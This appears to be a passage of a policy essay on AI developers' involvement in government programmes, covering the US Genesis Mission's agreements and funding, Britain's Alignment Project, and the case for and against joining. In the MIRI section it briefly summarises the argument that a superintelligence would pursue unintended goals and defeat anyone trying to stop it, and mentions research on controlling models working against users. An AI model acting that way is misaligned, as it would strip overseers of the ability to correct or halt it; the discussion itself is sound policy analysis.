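His order was narrower. The Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories, would connect its supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories in a single platform. Researchers would use it to train models for particular fields of science and to build AI agents that test hypotheses. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

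Trump did not mention AGI or superintelligence. He set rules for cybersecurity, vetting and classified data, but none for testing whether the models are dangerous. The energy secretary must report every year on the mission's progress and its partnerships with companies, but only to the president.

The mission has grown since then. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists new challenges, from childhood cancer to the electricity grid. In one, the Pentagon and the agency responsible for nuclear warheads will speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components. Companies that joined to help scientists now belong to a programme that also does weapons work, though they had some warning because Trump had included national security sites from the start. Officials did not name the models for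 this work.

### What the 24 agreements require

On December 18, 2025, the U.S. Department of Energy announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). Such memorandums normally record what the parties intend to do without binding them to do it.

OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) presents its memorandum with the department as a framework for sharing information and discussing possible later agreements, which would define any projects. Anthropic announced a "multi-year partnership", but wrote only that it "seeks to provide" Claude and a team of engineers. Neither company mentioned a duty to supply a model, accept a particular use or stay in the programme.

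The government promised little in return. Trump's order depends on Congress providing the money, and nobody can use it to enforce a right against the government. A company that wants firm terms on publication or ownership of results has to negotiate them in a later contract. Companies must also accept the mission's rules on classified information and exports to get access to government data.

The memorandums probably changed little at first, since both developers were already working with the laboratories. OpenAI had installed models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from the nuclear weapons laboratories share. Anthropic had introduced Claude at Lawrence Livermore.

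### Who is paying for it

The American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted that Trump's order provided no funding. A budget law passed that July had already given the Department of Energy $150 million for AI and its nuclear weapons agency another $115 million. Much larger sums followed in 2026.

| Source | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15 federal agencies, July 2026 | Over $5 billion | Research awards, funding opportunities, data and facilities |
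| The president's request to Congress for 2027 | $1.2 billion | A new office to oversee the mission |
| Companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, July 2026 | Over $800 million | Compute, models, expertise and some direct funding |
| Eleven companies, October 2026 | $2.4 billion | AI tools and compute credits |

The amounts may overlap, so adding them up could exaggerate the total.

The Department of Energy chose 278 projects in July. GovConWire reports that universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. It also reports that the National Science Foundation will spend $380 million on 20 automated laboratories. Skinner reports that the Pentagon expects to commit over $200 million in the 2026 financial year and over $1.3 billion in 2027. If the White House's total includes both sums, the military's share of the federal money is close to 30%.

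The administration wanted to pay for the new office with unspent money from a 2021 infrastructure law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) explains, but the House Appropriations Committee left the transfer out of its bill. But it proposed $8.53 billion for the department's existing Office of Science, $1.39 billion more than the president had requested, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

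Committee members said they strongly supported the mission's goals. But Kuo (2026) reports in *House Appropriators Pass the Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Energy and Water Appropriations* that they told the department Genesis projects must fit the original purpose of whatever existing programme pays for them. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) began releasing a large batch of its own funding bills on November 12. Both chambers must agree on the funding before it becomes law.

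Companies have mostly given their own products. In July, OpenAI offered about 2,000 researchers $4 million of access to its coding agent, Codex, or roughly $2,000 each (*Advancing the next era of national science*, 2026). It also offered $3 million of model use for two large research campaigns. Google Cloud (2026) promised $40 million in credits.

The October pledges were far larger. Nvidia promised $1 billion, the chipmaker AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Anthropic and Google promised $150 million each, and Anthropic's pledge covers three years, according to its *Partnerships* page. These five companies pledged $2 billion of the total, and six others pledged the remaining $400 million or so.

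Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* that nobody has explained how the companies will reserve the compute for scientists. The companies sell the same machine time to paying customers, so a credit is worth less to a researcher when demand is high. A credit also probably costs the company less than its face value, if the company counts it at the price it charges customers.

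### How Genesis differs from a project to build AGI

Each company in Genesis keeps its model weights, its other customers and its own plans for training the next model. Their spending is also on a different scale. OpenAI alone will spend about $5 billion every 11 days at the average rate of its existing commitments.

But the difference could shrink. Trump asked for a platform that can support large-scale model training, and called for faster AI development as well as faster science. The 2025 budget law funds early work on self-improving AI models for science and engineering. One of the July challenges is to design better chips, including for AI. Anthropic expects to use what it learns at the laboratories to improve its own tools, so helping scientists could also make frontier models more capable.

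A later president could also use the platform to pursue AGI, though the mission would need far more chips, which Congress would have to pay for. The House committee's insistence that money be spent on its original purpose is a modest obstacle. For now, joining Genesis is much closer to supplying an ambitious customer than to joining Aschenbrenner's project.

### Britain's Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests frontier models and studies their dangers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers. The backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Canada's AI safety institute and two British public funding agencies. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, but the launch announcement did not include the size of most other contributions.

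OpenAI added £5.6 million (about $7.5 million) in February 2026 and Microsoft also joined, bringing the fund to £27 million. The institute then announced its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each. The fund covers research on controlling models that might be working against their users and on understanding what happens inside models, as well as relevant parts of mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

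These grants were less than ten months old in early December, too soon to judge most research of this kind. The number of projects shows only that the institute found people to fund. Better evidence would be a method that a frontier developer adopts, or a result showing that a popular method does not work.

A developer could hire these researchers or give them grants directly. If it donates to a state-run fund instead, academics who would refuse a company's money may accept the government's, and they can criticise the developer's models without risking their next grant. OpenAI said its contribution would pay for more of the projects the institute had already vetted and would not influence the selection.

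That separation matters because the institute also tests the donors' models. Officials who rely on OpenAI for a fifth of a fund might hesitate to publish an embarrassing result. The British government could remove most of this worry by promising to replace any funding that a donor withdrew. Private gifts could also replace public money instead of adding to it if ministers cut the government's contribution in response.

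OpenAI has promised Genesis about 27 times as much as it gave the Alignment Project. The comparison is a little unfair, since product credits cost less to give than cash and OpenAI also funds its own safety research. Even so, a company that wants governments to understand the dangers of AI could afford to give the Alignment Project much more.

### Four ways to help a state

"Working with the government" covers very different choices, and a developer can make each one without the others. People who debate whether to work with the government often treat them as a single choice.

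| Choice | Example | What the state gains | What the giver can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff move to government | Researchers who join the AI Security Institute | People who understand frontier models | Their future work, though duties of secrecy remain |
| Supplying models | Discounted Claude and ChatGPT for government offices | A tool, and often engineers to help use it | Future access, if the developer runs the model itself |
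| Money or compute for capabilities | Credits for training scientific models in Genesis | More powerful or more widely used AI | Later instalments, but not what the state has learned |
| Money for safety research | Grants through the Alignment Project | Better tests and safeguards | Later instalments |

Even a few people who join a national programme can have a lot of influence. Ian Hogarth, an investor with a stake in Anthropic, proposed in the Financial Times in April 2023 that only a highly secure government facility should be allowed to work on what he called "God-like AI". Two months later the British government made him chair of the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined as its research director.

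However, their influence depends on what political leaders want. In 2024, the US government appointed Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, as head of safety at its AI Safety Institute. The next administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a more commercial and national security focus. The center still tests models, so it has kept more of its expertise than of its original mission.

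A developer can supply models to a government through an ordinary sale. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) describes an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, that gives public bodies a 40% discount with no minimum spend. Anthropic estimates that this will save them $1 billion, which would mean paying about $1.5 billion for usage that costs $2.5 billion at full price. OpenAI has a similar agreement that gives 50% off usage and runs until the end of 2028.

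These agencies can stop buying whenever they like, and a developer that relies on their money cannot easily replace it. The sales could therefore affect Anthropic's independence more than the Genesis donation could. About 500 federal, state and local organisations already use Claude, which also gives many civil servants a reason to object if another part of the government tries to ban it.

The Genesis credits fall somewhere between supplying models and funding capabilities. A biologist who uses Claude to analyse data does little to speed up the race, but a laboratory that uses the credits to develop self-improving models could speed it up much more.

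Safety research is the easiest choice to defend, though it can speed up AI development. Christiano helped develop a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, which later made ChatGPT useful enough to attract a mass market. He has argued that the work was worth it because it had only a modest effect on the pace of AI development and researchers needed a simple method to build on. A fund could lower this risk by favouring research on testing and oversight over research that mainly makes models easier to sell.

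### The case for joining

The largest American developers can now afford as much compute as a state can supply, although supporters of national projects often argue that a state can provide compute and security that a company cannot afford. The Department of Energy has the world's three fastest supercomputers, according to the House Science Committee, but El Capitan, the fastest, has about 44,000 AI chips, while the largest private data centres have several hundred thousand. In Genesis, the companies are giving compute to the state. A small nonprofit such as LawZero is in a different position, because public compute could determine whether it can test its ideas on a large model.

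The security argument is stronger. In a 2024 study of how to protect model weights, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND concluded that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to withstand attacks by the most capable states. But a company can accept that help without giving up control of its models.

Joining can also help a developer make its own models safer. Government scientists know which nuclear questions are dangerous, and much of that knowledge is secret. Anthropic worked with the nuclear weapons agency on a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and it was right 96% of the time in early tests. Anthropic would have struggled to build it as well alone, and the government did not need a stake in the company to help.

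Influence over the government's rules is harder to show. Anthropic signed its Genesis memorandum in December 2025, and within six months it had been in disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. Joining the science programme evidently gave it little protection from other parts of the government. Officials might have treated it worse if it had refused to join, but neither dispute offers much evidence of that.

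In a 2023 Politico article, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. He wanted the government to bring the leading companies together to work on alignment and to test dangerous systems in secure facilities. Such a project would answer to elected officials, whom voters can remove, whereas no one elected Anthropic's founders. It could also do research that no company would pay for alone because competitors would benefit equally.

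That argument supports public control of the most important decisions, but it does not show that any particular programme provides that control. Congress voted on some of the money for Genesis, but the president launched the mission and chose its aims by executive order. A company that joins because it respects democratic authority should ask whether legislators can see what the project is doing and stop it.

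A full merger would also remove a competitor, which can ease the pressure to cut precautions. None of the four choices in the table removes one. Anthropic and OpenAI both belong to the Genesis consortium but compete as hard as before, so there is no basis for crediting the mission with slowing the domestic race.

### The case for staying out

A developer inside a national project may lose the right to refuse work. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that even an outside supplier can face serious consequences for refusing. Genesis members can still refuse work, since they signed no promise to accept every use. They could lose that right once laboratories depend on a model and officials can call its withdrawal a threat to national security.

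A company that joins a national programme could also lose some of its freedom to publish. If it discovers a dangerous ability in a model while working with classified data, it may not be allowed to warn anyone outside the project. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the questions a nuclear classifier looks for would help people trying to build nuclear weapons. A company can protect its freedom to publish by keeping classified work in a separate team and doing most of its safety research elsewhere, but that team may then be unable to share things its colleagues need to know.

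Joining could speed up the race between countries. Trump described Genesis as part of a race, and Chinese officials can read its list of weapons challenges. Supporters can answer that most of the money goes to science and that Beijing runs a similar programme to spread AI through research and industry. This fairly answers the charge that Genesis is a secret AGI project, but not the worry about the programme's language. Companies that want less rivalry could ask for joint projects with foreign scientists, which Trump's order allows.

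A respected developer also lends a project legitimacy. Officials can cite Anthropic's involvement as evidence that careful people approve, even if Anthropic has no say over what happens. Joining can make a project both safer and more likely to succeed, and one effect can offset the other.

Suppose a national project has a 30% chance of building superintelligence first, and a 30% chance of causing a disaster if it does. Its competitors are safer, with a 10% chance of disaster. The overall risk is

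0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16%

Now suppose a careful developer joins. Its researchers cut the project's risk to 20%, but their skill raises its chance of finishing first to 50%:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%

The developer has made a small improvement. If its researchers had cut the project's risk only to 25%, the total would have been 17.5%, and joining would have made things worse. The numbers are invented, but a developer that expects to make a reckless project a little safer also needs to consider how much it will help that project win. If the project would have won anyway, almost any improvement in its safety is worthwhile.

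Leaving a national programme may be harder than joining one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb. By his own account, security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to promise not to discuss his reasons with colleagues. His departure did not slow the project, and few others could learn from it. In June 1945, a group of the project's scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, tried to change policy from inside by urging the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. The government rejected their advice.

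Scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak publicly and campaigned for civilian control of nuclear technology. Their inside knowledge made them credible, so this history gives some support for joining and a strong argument for keeping the freedom to leave and talk.

### People who want nobody to build superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, think neither a careful company nor a careful state could build superintelligence safely with current methods. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems without understanding the result and cannot reliably give them the intended goals. A superintelligence built this way would pursue other goals and be able to defeat anyone who tried to stop it. On this view, both risks in the calculation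 above are close to 100%, so moving researchers from one project to another achieves nothing.

MIRI still wants governments to act. Its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, compares several strategies, including an American national project. Barnett and Scher prefer that countries build the legal and technical ability to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, and then use it. Like Katzke and Futerman, they fear that a national project would lead to war or to a loss of control.

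Critics can reply that a halt is unlikely, and that if careful people all stay away, the project will go ahead with less careful ones. This argument has some force, but it resembles Anthropic's reasons for taking Gulf money and for giving up its unconditional pause. Anyone who relies on it should be able to name a point at which they would leave. Yudkowsky and Soares could also be wrong about how hard alignment is, and if careful methods have a fair chance of working, it matters a great deal who builds the technology.

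Some of the four choices are compatible with MIRI's position. A government enforcing a halt would need staff who can recognise a dangerous training run, and research on how to check that other countries are complying. Scientists could keep using existing models to study cancer. In October 2025, Yoshua Bengio signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. He has since accepted state money for LawZero, so he evidently sees no conflict between opposing a race and letting governments fund safety research.

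### Conditions for joining

A developer could give $150 million in compute credits over three years, the size of Anthropic's pledge to Genesis, in 12 quarterly instalments of $12.5 million, and attach five conditions.

| Condition | How the developer could enforce it | Where enforcement fails |
|---|---|---|
| The credits pay only for a published list of civilian projects | It runs the models on its own computers and closes accounts that break the rule | It cannot see how others later use the results |
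| A fifth of the credits, $30 million, go to safety testing | It sets this share aside before releasing the rest | Officials may cut their own spending on safety |
| Researchers may publish safety findings after a 60-day check for secrets | It withholds the next instalment | No court is likely to order officials to release classified work |
| An independent board must approve any very large training run | It cannot, unless Congress creates the board by law | A president may ignore or replace the board |
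| The government will not punish the developer for leaving | It can sue | A court case takes months, and officials may use a different law |

The developer can enforce the first two conditions itself because it keeps control of the compute. It would lose most of that control if it delivered the model weights to a classified network, as Anthropic found with the Pentagon. It should therefore decide where the model will run before negotiating anything else.

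Paying in instalments gives the developer some power over publication, but less each year. If officials break the agreement after four payments, the developer has paid $50 million and can withhold $100 million. By the last quarter it can withhold only $12.5 million. Even $100 million is about 2% of what federal agencies have committed to Genesis, so officials who cared strongly about keeping something secret would probably give up the money. Together, the 11 companies that made pledges in October could threaten to withhold up to $2.4 billion, but Nvidia and AMD mainly sell chips and have less reason to join a dispute over safety research.

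The conditions need to be in a contract, since a memorandum of understanding would give the developer almost nothing to enforce. Even then, American courts usually award money when the government breaks a contract and seldom order it to do what it promised. The president might also override the contract with the Defense Production Act.

Congress could do more by writing the board and the list of permitted uses into the law that funds the project, as the House committee tried to restrict Genesis money to its original purposes. The developer would have to ask for this before joining, while officials still want its name and engineers. It could also start with a smaller commitment, such as one year of credits for safety testing, and see whether officials let the researchers publish an unwelcome result.
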